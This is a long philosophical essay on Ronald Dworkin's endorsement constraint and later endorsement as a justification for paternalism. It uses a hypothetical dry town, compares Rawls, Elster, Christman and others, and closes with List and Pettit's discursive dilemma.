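The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism) argued that holding someone to a value he rejects can't improve his life, even if the value is sound. This claim is called the endorsement constraint. It implies that a town can't make a man's life better by overruling him while he still wants his evenings at the bar. If the constraint is true, many attempts to impose values on people for their own good fail to improve those people's lives.

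### The challenge model of a good life

Ronald Dworkin set out his argument in the lectures "Foundations of Liberal Equality" (1990). He distinguished a person's volitional interests, which are in getting what they happen to want, from their critical interests, which are in getting what they ought to want. Dworkin counted sailing well among his own volitional interests, because he enjoyed it but didn't think that people who never cared for sailing should have. Being close to his children was a critical interest, because he thought he would be making a mistake if he didn't want it.

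The endorsement constraint concerns critical interests. Ronald Dworkin preferred the constitutive view, on which nothing contributes to the value of a person's life unless that person endorses it. He rejected the additive view, on which a life is good if it contains good things, and somewhat better if the person also values them. He gave the example of a misanthrope whom many people love. If the misanthrope thinks their love is worthless, it does little for his life.

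Ronald Dworkin's reason was a theory of what makes a life good. Dye, in a review of *Dworkin and His Critics*, explains that Dworkin contrasted two models. On the impact model, a life is good to the degree that the world is better because somebody lived it. On the challenge model, a life has value as a performance, just as a difficult dive can be worth doing well even though it leaves nothing behind. Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, summarises the challenge model as the view that a good life responds appropriately to the challenge a person ought to face.

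Compulsion fits badly with this picture of living well as a performance. If a teacher presses a pupil's fingers onto the right keys, the right notes sound, but the pupil hasn't played well. A town that makes a man sober against his convictions seems to be doing the same thing. The town might answer that it has only removed one bad option and left him free to choose among the rest. Ronald Dworkin rejected this defence too. He denied that people live better when their choices have been "narrowed, simplified and bowdlerized by others in advance" (quoted in Sládeček, *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, 2021). Judging what to do in one's circumstances is part of the performance, so a person whose neighbours have already made that judgment has less scope to perform well.

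The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka reached the same conclusion without the challenge model. He wrote that "no life goes better by being led from the outside" according to values that the person doesn't endorse. He called policies self-defeating if they try to bypass people's beliefs about value. His objection to paternal government, unlike Mill's and Kant's, is that it won't work. If the ban is meant to improve the man's life by making him sober, but sobriety can't improve his life until he sees value in it, then the ban doesn't benefit him while he still disagrees.

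#### What the constraint leaves alone

The constraint has no bearing on the twenty residents who voted for the ban to protect drinkers' families. It also allows that the ban can help a drinker through things he does value, such as his health. Most people who like beer also want to stay healthy. A man who despises sobriety may be glad at sixty that he is not ill, and he will have endorsed being healthy all along.

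Ronald Dworkin called this kind of interference volitional paternalism, and he objected to it much less. For example, the state makes people wear seat belts on the assumption that they already want to avoid injury. Wolfe (1994), in *Liberalism and Paternalism*, argues that the category is too elastic to serve its purpose. Anyone seeking the best way to live presumably wants a good life. If that want counts, a government could describe a ban on immoral ways of living as helping people get what they want. To prevent this, a defender of the constraint has to say that only fairly specific wants count, such as wanting to keep one's liver, and not merely wanting to live well. That seems reasonable, though it will be hard to decide how specific a want must be.

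Wolfe also complains that Ronald Dworkin writes as if everyone had profound ethical convictions. Many people have never thought much about drinking. They drink because their friends do and the law allows bars to open. A different law would have given them different habits and probably different opinions. The constraint is hardest to reject when a group overrides a considered conviction. When a resident has no such conviction, the group has less to override, but that doesn't mean he already endorses what the majority prefers.

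### Whether endorsement is necessary or only helpful

The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in "Indirect Perfectionism" (1995), asked how strongly Kymlicka meant his claim. Hurka is a perfectionist, meaning he thinks the state may promote good ways of living as such. Sládeček reports that Hurka distinguished two readings of the constraint. On the strong reading, an activity has no value at all for a person who doesn't endorse it. On the weak reading, the activity may have value anyway, and endorsement adds more.

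Hurka thought the strong reading absurd, because a work can have value even if its maker thinks little of it. Franz Kafka, Ludwig Wittgenstein and the painter Francis Bacon were all unwilling to show the public some of their works because they were dissatisfied with them, and some of these works are masterpieces.

The weak reading is more believable, but it doesn't rule out state promotion of the good. Suppose an evening of reading philosophy is worth 6 to a man who sees no point in it and 9 to a man who does, while an evening of television that he endorses is worth 4. Persuading him to read would be best, since it would raise the value of his evening from 4 to 9, but forcing him to read would still raise it from 4 to 6. In general, compulsion improves a life whenever the better activity is worth more without endorsement than the worse activity is worth with it. Only the strong reading rules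 this out, because it sets the value of every unendorsed activity at zero.

This part of Hurka's argument seems right, and it means that anyone who relies on the constraint has to defend the strong reading. The masterpieces are less decisive, because the greatness of a novel doesn't show that writing it made the novelist's life better *for him*, which is what the constraint is about. Kafka is also an odd example of a man who rejected a value. He cared enormously about literature, and his mistake was to doubt that his own work met a standard he accepted. To refute the strong reading, we would need someone who thought literature was pointless, wrote a masterpiece under orders, and was better off for it. Whether such a person would be better off is much less obvious than it is in Kafka's case.

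#### Forbidding only the worst

Hurka also argued that a law can improve a person's life without pushing him towards the best one. In his example, a person can choose among ten activities, and the tenth is evil, not just less valuable than the others. If a law forbids only the tenth, someone who would have chosen it might do something worthless instead. He has still moved from something bad to something neutral, which is an improvement whether or not he endorses it. Hurka accused Kymlicka of overlooking this because Kymlicka had a "sunnier picture of human options".

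Hurka's example is the view of people who want to ban homosexuality because they consider it evil in itself. Sládeček finds the choice perplexing, since only some people hold that view, often for religious reasons that a state shouldn't enforce on everyone else. He adds that no one could legitimately endorse really evil choices, such as making other people suffer. This last reply doesn't address the relevant case, an activity that is bad only for the person who does it. But the example does expose a weakness in the argument. The argument justifies a ban to anyone who already accepts the majority's ranking of the ten activities, and the ten residents who think drinking is sinful could use it word for word.

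Hurka thought that endorsing a worthless activity can't give it value, so banning it takes nothing away from the people who enjoyed it. Sládeček answers that the ban takes away their enjoyment. If pleasure is a human good, an evening of beer and bad jokes has some value, and the sixty have to count it.

### Mistakes, changes of mind and integrity

Wilkinson (2003), in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, rejects the constraint for three reasons. One concerns important mistakes people make about their lives. Wilkinson argues that for some kinds of mistake the constraint is either not credible or too narrow to rule out as much paternalism as Ronald Dworkin wanted. He sorts the mistakes using Amartya Sen's distinction between basic value judgements, which a person would hold whatever the facts were, and judgements that depend on the facts.

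Suppose a resident of the dry town values heavy drinking because he believes it makes him a warmer father, but his children are afraid of him. If the constraint implies that he can't benefit from being stopped, it is hard to believe, because he is failing by his own standard. Exempting judgements that rest on false beliefs makes the constraint more plausible, but it also allows a paternalist to interfere with a great many choices, because few people's opinions about how to live are free of factual errors.

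Wilkinson's next objection is that the constraint can't be applied sensibly when people change their minds. A woman may spend her twenties in a convent, thinking it the best of lives, and decide at fifty that she wasted those years. If we go by her present opinion, the years lost their value long after they were over, but if we go by her opinion at the time, she can't be right that she made a mistake. Her later judgement draws on more experience but may still be worse, as with the poets Derek Parfit described, whose judgement of their own work declines as they age. Ronald Dworkin did allow later endorsement to count, within limits.

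The last objection is to Ronald Dworkin's main argument for the constraint, which appeals to integrity, roughly a person's living by his own convictions. Wilkinson thinks that others cannot directly take away a person's integrity, as people ordinarily understand the word. A man who is locked up for his beliefs may keep all of it. In one of Ronald Dworkin's own cases, a Jehovah's Witness asks for a blood transfusion although his faith forbids it. Ronald Dworkin held that the man's right to autonomy entitles him to the transfusion. Yet the man is choosing against the convictions he has lived by, so if integrity were what mattered, the doctors would seem to have a reason to refuse him. Respect for integrity can therefore conflict with opposition to paternalism, which makes it a poor foundation for that opposition.

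#### Admirable lives and lives worth choosing

Richard Arneson attacked the challenge model itself. By Dye's account, he thought Ronald Dworkin had confused an admirable life with a choice-worthy one. A girl who brings up four younger brothers in a refugee camp may respond superbly to her circumstances, and we admire her for it, but no parent would choose that life for a daughter. Conversely, a man who stays sober only because the shops sell no alcohol deserves no credit for it, but might still have the life a friend would wish for him. Dye was unsure whether Ronald Dworkin makes this mistake. But the model does have some surprising results. Clayton notes that on this theory an unjustly large share of wealth doesn't benefit its owner, because he then faces the wrong challenge. Many people would say he has a better life than he deserves. Ronald Dworkin later denied that his political theory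 depended on the model, although he still thought the model supported it.

Arneson's distinction is the most damaging of these criticisms, because the pupil at the piano was convincing only as an example of a bad performance. The constraint needs a different argument if it is about whether a life is good for the person living it. But examples on Arneson's side can easily mislead too. If we imagine that the sober man now gets on better with his daughter, we have given him something he already valued. The example supports Arneson only if sobriety improves the man's life even when it brings him nothing he already values, and it is far from clear that it does.

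Arneson also argued that someone who accepts the constraint should not object to all strong paternalism. People often think an activity valuable without making it their aim. A man who drinks on the sofa every evening may agree that learning the cello would be a better use of his time. If somebody forces him to learn it, he is doing something he values, so the constraint appears to be satisfied. Sládeček replies that valuing the cello doesn't amount to approving of being forced to learn it. The man may rank achievement above leisure and still want his leisure, and he would have reason to complain if anyone took it away. This defends the man's liberty well, but it doesn't quite answer Arneson, who was asking whether his life would go better.

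#### Accepting a policy without endorsing its value

Sládeček wants to leave the state some room to promote good things. He points out that people can accept a policy as justified without endorsing the value it promotes. Someone may approve of spending public money on an old building he will never visit, or think schools are right to teach Shakespeare although he hasn't read a play since leaving school. A council that builds running paths treats joggers better than people who prefer reality television, but the television watchers have no serious complaint because nobody is making them run.

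In the terms used here, these people approve of the policy but don't endorse the value. This is common, and it shows that a state can favour some activities over others without disrespecting anyone. But it doesn't show that the value improves their lives. The man who pays for the running path but never runs hasn't had his life improved by running. The reply also works much better for paths than for prohibitions, as Sládeček intends. He accepts that a wife might switch off her husband's television to make him read, but not that the police might. He also imagines girls whose community expects them to leave school early. He thinks the state may show them other ways to live and press the community to change, but may not punish girls who know the alternatives and still choose the traditional role.

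### Whether a person's good must be able to engage that person

A claim about what it means for something to be good *for* someone might support the constraint better than the challenge model does. In "Facts and Values" (1986), Peter Railton argued that what is intrinsically good for a person must be connected with what he would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive if he were rational and aware. A view on which it might not appeal to him even then would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". One can say that a painting is good although a certain man will never like it, but it is stranger to say that a life of painting would be good for him although nothing about it could ever appeal to him, however well he understood it.

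Railton's condition is much weaker than Ronald Dworkin's, because it concerns how a person *would* respond. Railton proposed that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he had full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. "Moral Realism", another of his papers from the same year, describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him, although he doesn't want them.

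A resident might therefore gain from sobriety even while he resents the ban, provided that he would want to be sober if he knew everything relevant. This undoes Kymlicka's argument that imposing values is always self-defeating. But the group then has the difficult task of showing that this particular member, with his temperament and history, would be drawn to the value if he understood it.

But a person with complete knowledge of every life he could lead might be bored by everything, or horrified, and it isn't obvious why an ordinary man should care what such a person wants for him. Connie Rosati's "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996) addresses this problem. Internalism, in this debate, is the view that a person's good must be able to engage that person. For something to be good for a person, Rosati requires that she would care about it on behalf of her actual self under improved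 conditions, and that those conditions be ones whose results she would care about now, when she is merely awake, calm, undrugged, thinking clearly and not overlooking information that is easy to get. A philosopher therefore can't invent an ideal self for someone and announce its verdicts, because the person must be able to see for herself why those verdicts matter. This partly answers Berlin's objection to speaking for a person's "real" self.

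#### People who don't care about what is good for them

Some people seem indifferent to things that are plainly good for them. A man with severe depression may feel nothing about his health, his friends or the birth of his grandchild, but it would be wrong to conclude that these things have stopped being good for him. Railton and Rosati can account for this case because depression interferes with clear thinking and with imagining the future, so the man's response now doesn't show how he would respond under better conditions.

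A harder case is a recluse who has had good friends, remembers exactly what it was like, reasons perfectly well, and still finds that friendship means nothing to him. The objector says that his life would be better with friends. An internalist has to say that friendship is good for nearly everyone but not for him. Alexander Sarch (2011) examined five arguments that Rosati gives for internalism and concluded that none succeeds, so the internalist can't assume that the objector is wrong.

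Intuitions about the recluse are hard to trust because friends are useful. They notice when he is ill, and they make it more likely that he will one day care about something. Without these benefits or any enjoyment on his part, people are simply visiting a man who would rather they left. Some readers will still think the visits make him better off. Such paternalistic judgements are most plausible for goods that almost everyone values, like health and friendship, and most people do not count sobriety among them. A group that relies on the objection needs to show both that some things are good for people who could never care about them and that its own favoured value is one of these.

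### What it is to endorse something

Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) gives one account of what endorsing is. People have desires, such as the desire for a drink, and desires about their desires. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who both crave the drug and can't help taking it. The unwilling addict wants not to act on his craving, and when he does, he feels that a force other than himself has moved him. The willing addict is pleased with his craving and would try to bring it back if it faded. Frankfurt says that a person identifies with a desire when he wants it to be the one that moves him to act. He called a creature with no such preferences a wanton.

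This explains how a resident can vote for the ban and later bang on the door of the closed bar. He identifies with his desire to stay sober, which the ban supports. His neighbour identifies with his wish to drink, so he experiences the same ban as something other people impose on him.

Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that a desire doesn't gain authority just by being about another desire. If I can be alienated from my craving, I can also be alienated from my wish to be rid of it, perhaps because I only picked up that wish from my mother. A third desire, about that wish, would have the same problem. Frankfurt later answered that the series ends when a person is satisfied with a desire, meaning that he has no inclination to change it. Watson appealed instead to what the person judges worth pursuing.

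Watson's suggestion seems closer to the truth about values. Frankfurt allowed that someone might identify with a desire on a whim, without thinking it good, whereas a person who endorses sobriety sees a point in it. But judgement alone isn't enough. The man on the sofa judges that the cello is worth learning, yet has no wish to be moved by that judgement. Accepting a value as a reason of one's own probably takes both a belief that it has some merit and a willingness to be guided by that belief.

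### Whose values a majority vote applies

If what matters is how a person would respond on reflection, it also matters whose standard a paternalist uses. Ben-Moshe (2023) considers this issue for doctors in *Internal and External Paternalism*. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood, and a doctor gives it anyway because society considers the patient's religious beliefs mistaken. Ben-Moshe calls this external paternalism because the standard comes entirely from outside the patient.

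His contrasting case is Mr. R., a married man of forty-two who is thrown from a horse and will need a wheelchair and a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days after the accident, with his mind clear, he asks the doctors to disconnect the ventilator. Two years earlier, he had thought about exactly this kind of accident and told his wife that she and the children mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse the request can say that it conflicts with the values Mr. R. has long lived by. This is internal paternalism, because the intern judges the request by the patient's own values. These may be the values of his "true" self, which show in his past, or of an "ideal" self, the person he would be with a better imagination or fewer contradictions.

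A person may still resent being overruled in the name of his ideal self. Ben-Moshe therefore also asks whether the person could come to recognise the standard's authority by deliberating from his current point of view. A change of mind caused by a blow to the head wouldn't count. This condition resembles Rosati's second requirement. Ben-Moshe argues that paternalism is easiest to justify when the standard is the person's own and the person could come to see that it is. If Mr. R. has discussed his decision thoroughly over a long period and still wants to die, the doctors should give up and concede that this may be what he really values.

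A majority vote could in principle be internal paternalism. Each of the twenty-five residents who voted to save drinkers from themselves might have asked what the drinkers would want when sober. But the town's ban applies to forty people. One of them has told his wife for years that he longs to stop. Another says that he lives for his daughter's visits and is usually drunk when she comes. A third has thought about it carefully and prefers evenings with his friends to a longer life. The ban might enforce the first man's own values, and arguably the second man's, but it imposes other people's values on the third. Ben-Moshe doesn't assume that everyone's ideal self wants the same things, so there is no single answer to what the drinkers would want.

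The vote also supplies the wrong evidence. Ben-Moshe says that doctors who act on a patient's deeper values should know him well or consult somebody who does, talk with him at length, and beware of putting their own values in place of his. In a town of a hundred people, neighbours might manage some of this before polling day. But the count records what sixty people think the town should do, and if the ballot is secret, nobody can tell from it which residents disagreed. The vote also has no equivalent of the point at which Mr. R.'s doctors give up. The bar can stay closed even if the third man explains himself at every meeting and convinces everyone that he means it.

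A ban that the majority passes for people's own good is therefore external paternalism toward anyone whose considered values are against it, whatever the voters intended. The twenty-five could come closer to internal paternalism by setting up a register to which drinkers add their own names. Bars would have to turn those drinkers away, even on nights when they had changed their minds. The first man might sign it, the second might sign after talking with his daughter, and the third could stay off it and go on meeting his friends.

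## Philosophical arguments on endorsement that comes after the imposition

The man who prefers evenings with his friends to a longer life may change his mind. Suppose the town closes the bar over his objections, and five years later he says that he sleeps better, likes his mornings and would stay sober even if he moved to the next town. He now seems to endorse sobriety. But for those five years nobody in town could buy a drink, and most of his neighbours approved of the ban. If living under a value tends to make people accept it, his acceptance may be only an effect of the ban.

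If people come to approve of whatever values they live under, their approval is much less informative than a friend's recommendation of a book, which is informative partly because she might have disliked it. Residents of a dry town would praise sobriety, just as residents of a town with compulsory drinking at festivals would praise the festivals. Anyone who relies on later endorsement therefore needs a way to tell whether a person recognized something good in the value or merely got used to it.

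### The parent's wager

Parents often rely on later endorsement, as when they take a six-year-old to the dentist without her agreement and expect her to be glad of it one day. Gerald Dworkin described this as a wager on the child's later recognition that the restrictions were wise. He called it future-oriented consent, because it depends on what the child will come to welcome. He meant it as a moral limit on parents' power, so a restriction is harder to justify if they don't expect her ever to see the point of it.

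In *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill says a passer-by may seize him because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. In The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, the philosopher C. L. Ten expects people whose judgement was impaired in some such way to be grateful afterwards. But Ten says that later consent isn't necessary, and that the interference wouldn't become wrong if the man condemned the passer-by.

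Gerald Dworkin was wary of extending to adults the parent's wager that a child will later approve of the restrictions. Defenders of a "real" will had already done so, and he thought Berlin had sufficiently exposed the dangers. He was more comfortable when the consent came first, as when Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas once he hears the Sirens. The crew may disregard his change of mind because he foresaw it and asked them to guard against it, whereas the man in the dry town gave no such order.

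Gerald Dworkin used predicted hindsight in one adult case. A driver knows the risks of going without a seat belt but says that the nuisance of fastening it matters more to him. Dworkin predicts that after a bad accident the driver would admit that the nuisance wasn't so great. This is better evidence than the sober man's testimony, because the driver's mind would have been changed by an injury rather than by years of obeying a seat-belt law. Even so, Dworkin noticed that "consequences" here covers both whether a man will break his legs and how he will weigh broken legs against convenience. People are more reluctant to let others overrule them on how to weigh such things.

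### Rawls's two converts

In his discussion of paternalism in section 39 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He thought they would protect themselves against failures of their own reason by authorising others to act for them if they were children, seriously injured or mentally disturbed. Anyone using this authority would have to be able to argue that, once the person's reason developed or returned, he would agree that they had done the best thing for him.

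Rawls then gave an example to show that later agreement isn't enough. Two people of sound mind hold different religious beliefs. Somebody forces both through a psychological process that converts each to the other's view, and in time both hold their new beliefs conscientiously. Rawls concluded that we still may not do this to them.

Suppose a Catholic and a Baptist are each converted to the other's faith, and both later accept the change. If their later acceptance made the conversions right, it would also be right to put them through the process again and convert them back, since they would accept that too. Later acceptance would then justify converting the Catholic in either direction, so it can't show that either conversion was good for her.

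Rawls added two requirements. First, the person's reason or will must evidently have failed or be absent. Second, whoever intervenes must be guided by the principles of justice and by what they know of the person's more permanent aims. If they know nothing of those aims, they must assume the person wants what it is rational to want whatever else one wants, such as liberty and income. The two converts had not lost their reason, and nobody consulted their aims. Rawls thought methods of education must respect the same limits.

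The example is convincing that the converts were wronged, but it leaves open whether their new beliefs are now their own. The new Catholic may pray as sincerely as anyone else in the church, and it would be odd to tell her that she doesn't really believe.

### Ronald Dworkin's limits on later endorsement

Ronald Dworkin had particular reason to worry about manufactured endorsement because he accepted the endorsement constraint. If every endorsement counted, a government could make an imposed life good by brainwashing people into liking it.

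Ronald Dworkin argued that a later endorsement counts only if the method of securing it did not weaken the person's "ability to consider the critical merits of the change in a reflective way". He meant this condition to exclude endorsement produced by chemical or electrical brainwashing or by fear. He added that the paternalism must be short and limited enough not to restrict the person's choices significantly if the endorsement never comes. Robert Young discusses Dworkin's answer in a chapter of Ten's collection *Mill's On Liberty* (2009).

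In *Liberalism and Paternalism*, Wolfe objects that these limits are arbitrary, because Ronald Dworkin concedes that people can come to endorse what others forced on them but refuses to count some of those cases. This objection seems wrong about the limit on methods, because Ronald Dworkin had a reason for it. On his challenge model, an endorsement that bypasses the person's judgement is no part of living well. A reader who rejects that model will need another reason for the limit.

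The limit on duration is harder to defend in this way. A man who thinks carefully about sobriety after twenty dry years may be reflecting just as well as a man who does so after six months. The limit reduces what people lose if they never come to endorse the value. That is a sensible aim, but it has no bearing on whether the endorsement of those who do is genuine. The word "short" is also too vague to help a town council decide whether five years is too long.

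It is also unclear how much reflection endorsement should require. Clayton (2013), in *Liberal Equality*, explains that Ronald Dworkin's later book *Justice for Hedgehogs* made authenticity part of living well, and that an authentic person endorses her goals after serious reflection on their merits. But some believers take their duties from scripture without asking whether those duties serve their own interest in living well. Clayton argues that requiring them to reflect as Dworkin recommends would be unjust. A woman might fast unquestioningly because her congregation does. The rule about methods lets her endorsement count if her ability to question the practice is intact. A stricter rule that counted only endorsements people had scrutinised would impose a value of its own on anyone who thinks it presumptuous to scrutinise God's commands.

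### The fox and the grapes

People can also come to accept a restriction without anyone drugging or threatening them. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the fox in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to a restricted set of options. Elster was criticising utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, he seems to lose nothing by going without them, and a government could do well by this standard just by getting people to want less. The fox in the fable changes his belief about the grapes, not his taste for them, but a fox who lost his taste for grapes would raise the same problem.

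Elster thought some adjustments were compatible with autonomy, as when a Stoic deliberately trains himself to be content with what he has. The fox's change of heart happens without his awareness, because wanting what he can't get is uncomfortable. Elster also noticed that people who adapt as the fox does usually disparage what they can't have, whereas people who deliberately shape their own character tend to find more to like in what they do have.

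He also suggested that a preference learned from experience usually survives when the old option returns, while an adapted one is likely to reverse. The dry town could therefore test the man's preference by reopening the bar. If he walks past it, he probably hadn't just adapted to its absence. While the bar stays shut, it is hard for anyone, including the man himself, to know which kind of preference he has.

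In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), a book about development work, Serene Khader warns that the label "adaptive" is easy to misuse against people who have few options. A woman who eats less than she needs so that her husband and sons can eat more may care a great deal about her own health, but have decided that she can't risk losing her husband's goodwill. An aid worker may wrongly conclude that she has learned not to care about her health. Khader argues that deprived people often make sensible bargains from a bad position, and that someone whose preferences have adapted in one part of life may judge well in others.

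Khader reserves her criticism for preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up under better ones. Even then, she wants outsiders to talk with the person and improve her conditions rather than dismiss what she says. In the dry town, a woman whose husband used to drink the rent money may be delighted with the ban. It would be insulting to explain this away as adaptation, since she understands her situation better than her critics do. But she might have preferred a bank account of her own if she had been offered one, in which case she genuinely approves of the ban, but as the best option she had.

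### Learning how one came by a value

The philosopher John Christman thought that whether a desire is a person's own depends on its history. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he asked whether a person would have resisted the process that gave her the desire if she had attended to it. She must be minimally rational and not deceiving herself, and nothing may be inhibiting her ability to reflect. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he put the test in terms of alienation. A value isn't a person's own if reflecting on how she acquired it would make her feel alienated from it, which means feeling it as a constraint and wanting to be rid of it, not just judging it mistaken.

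Suppose the sober man discovers that the council secretly paid his friends to praise sobriety. Under Christman's later test, the value wasn't really his if he now recoils from sobriety itself, but it is his if he still likes his sober mornings, however furious he is with the council. The test is attractive because it lets him decide, and because it lets him keep a value whose origins embarrass him, as many people do who first went to the opera to impress somebody and still love it thirty years later.

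But sufficiently thorough training can teach people to approve of the training itself. A sect that teaches children that doubt is a sin may produce adults who thank the elders even after learning exactly how the elders shaped them. Christman's conditions on reflection are meant to deal with such cases. Somebody still has to decide which kinds of training inhibit reflection, however, and the sect member's own answer can't settle it, so Christman's test requires much the same judgement about methods as Ronald Dworkin's rule.

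### Values that somebody had to instil

A more general objection is that other people instilled every value a person has. A woman examines one of her values by using her other values. If she gives up opera because she has come to think it snobbish, she may have learned to hate snobbery from her father. To check that value she needs another, which also came from outside her. Watson found this regress in Frankfurt's account of desires about desires. If a value had to be free of outside influence to be one's own, nobody would have any values of their own.

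The objection defeats the requirement that a person get outside everything she was taught, but Christman doesn't impose that requirement. A person can examine any one of her values while relying on the rest, and later examine some of those, without ever getting outside everything she was taught. She does need the ability to carry out such checks, which other people can develop or stunt.

Compulsory schooling is a good test of this reply, because it lasts for years and shapes the abilities people later use to judge it. Gerald Dworkin mentions the argument that children will need education whatever they come to value. He also thought paternalism was easiest to defend when it strengthens a person's ability to choose later, as learning to read does. A girl whose teachers made her read can grow up to write a pamphlet against compulsory schooling. If she thanks her teachers instead, her thanks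 carry some weight, because they left her able to refuse. The school may also have made her recite a daily prayer, and she may be glad of that too, but reciting it did not help her decide whether to be glad.

Matthew Clayton draws a strict line between these two kinds of teaching in *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006) by comparing parents to the state. A state's basic laws are coercive, people mostly haven't chosen to live under them, and the laws profoundly affect their lives. Rawls thought that, for these reasons, the justification of those laws should not depend on any one religion or view of the good life. Clayton points out that parents' power over a young child has the same features, and concludes that parents should follow the same rule. They may insist that she brush her teeth, learn to read and treat other people fairly, but they shouldn't enrol her in a religion before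 she is old enough to decide for herself. The fact that she will probably be glad of it later doesn't justify enrolling her, since she would probably have been glad of a different religion if they had raised her in that one.

Many parents would find this conclusion startling. In *Family Values* (2014), Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that closeness between parents and children depends partly on parents' sharing what they care about, although they too insist that children must become able to make up their own minds. A father who kept his faith from his daughter would be hiding a large part of himself from her. Clayton can answer that she may learn all about his faith without being enrolled in it. That distinction is real for a fourteen-year-old, but it is much harder to maintain for a four-year-old whose whole family kneels before dinner.

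A group has much less excuse for imposing values on adults. Parents have to make some decisions before a child can have an opinion, but the sixty could have asked each of the forty, and in effect they did.

### One agreement reached in four ways

Suppose that four towns ban alcohol for their residents' own good, and that each has a resident called Tom who voted against the ban. Each Tom was of sound mind, knew the medical risks and preferred going to the bar. Five years later, each sincerely says that a sober life is better and that he would choose it wherever he lived. The four Toms came to this view in different ways.

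- **Drug:** the council secretly gave Tom a drug that reversed this one conviction and left the rest of his mind alone.
- **Punishment:** the council fined anyone who spoke in favour of drinking. Tom kept quiet, heard nobody disagree with the ban, and eventually stopped disagreeing with it himself.
- **Teaching:** a doctor held public meetings, presented her evidence and answered questions, and the owner of the closed bar had equal time to reply. Tom was free to stay at home, but he went and she persuaded him.
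- **Trial:** the council enforced the ban for a year, let the bar open again for three months, and then held a vote on repeal, which failed. Tom had changed his mind during the year and stayed sober when the bar reopened.

| Question | Drug | Punishment | Teaching | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Tom now welcome the ban's aim? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rawls: was it right to impose the ban on Tom for his own good? | No | No | No, though the meetings were fine | No |
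| Ronald Dworkin: did the method leave him able to reflect? | Disputable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Elster: would his view survive the bar's return? | Yes | Doubtful | Probably | Yes, it did |
| Christman: would he keep the value after learning how he got it? | Depends on Tom | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

People may later endorse an imposed value because it helped them, or only because the imposition changed them so that they would approve of it. Later endorsement alone can't distinguish these cases, so it isn't a sufficient test. Gerald Dworkin never proposed it as one for competent adults.

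The drug causes the most disagreement. Ronald Dworkin meant to exclude chemical brainwashing, but this drug leaves Tom able to think about alcohol as clearly as before, though from a different starting point. A defender of the rule can say that Tom had no chance to consider the change while it was happening. This reply seems right, but it means the rule must take into account how his mind changed as well as how well it works now. Elster's check would not detect the drug's influence, because Tom will avoid alcohol even when the bar is open. This is not an objection to Elster, who treated manipulation as a separate problem from adaptation, but a town that relied on reopening the bar as its test would be misled.

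Christman's two formulations may give different answers. Tom would certainly have resisted the drug if he had known about it, so he fails the version of 1991. By the version of 2009, he might learn the truth, call the council a gang of criminals and feel no wish to start drinking again. Sobriety would then be his own, unless the drug itself has distorted his reflection. (Anyone who uses these tests also has to decide whether the Tom before the drug or the Tom after it should have the last word.)

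Punishment does poorly on every test except later welcome, but a value imposed this way may still become the person's own. If the council abolished the fines and Tom still preferred sobriety after ten years of hearing people he respected argue for drinking, Ronald Dworkin and Christman could both accept that the value had become his. Rawls could accept this too, but would still say that the town had wronged Tom.

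Later agreement can do little to justify a ban, even when it comes from teaching. The sixty would like to cite Tom's change of mind in defence of the ban. If the doctor's reasons persuaded him, they could have done so with the bar open, so his agreement gives the town no reason for having closed it. If he agrees only because the bar is closed, his agreement is poor evidence that sobriety is good for him.

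The trial is an exception, because it may have taught Tom something he could learn only by living without alcohol, such as what his own Sunday mornings would be like. Mill accepted part of this argument in a passage from his *Principles of Political Economy* that Gerald Dworkin quotes. He wrote that the presumption in favour of a person's own judgement is legitimate when the judgement rests on actual experience, but not when the person makes it in advance and can't reverse it after experience has condemned it. Before the trial, Tom had little experience of sober life. Afterwards he could compare the two, and the three months with the bar open make it less likely that he had merely got used to the ban. The imposition contributed to a better judgement, so his later endorsement counts for more than it does in any of the other towns.

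Tom's endorsement counts only for Tom, however. The failure of the repeal vote shows what most residents wanted after trying both ways of living. But those who voted for repeal had tried both too, so nobody can now tell them that they don't know what they are missing. Rawls's objection to the first year also stands, because the council had no more right to experiment on competent adults than to convert them. The council could have avoided that objection by asking for volunteers, though Tom probably wouldn't have volunteered.

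## What voting theory shows about members who disagree

The dry town voted on only one question, and sixty residents got what they had voted for. Most groups decide many questions, and some of the answers affect others. Voting theorists have found that a fair rule can then commit a group to a goal that most, and occasionally all, of its members reject.

### A decision that no member accepts

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a company owned by its employees, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Suppose there are three employees, and they judge as follows.

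| Employee | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

If the employees vote on the three premises and act on the results, they all lose the pay rise, although none of them thinks they should. If they vote directly on the pay rise, they keep it, but the group then rejects a conclusion that follows from the three premises it accepts. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. It arises because a different pair of employees accepts each premise, so nobody accepts all three.

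Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. For example, two of three judges may find that there was a valid contract, and two may find that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, while only one believes both and would hold him liable.

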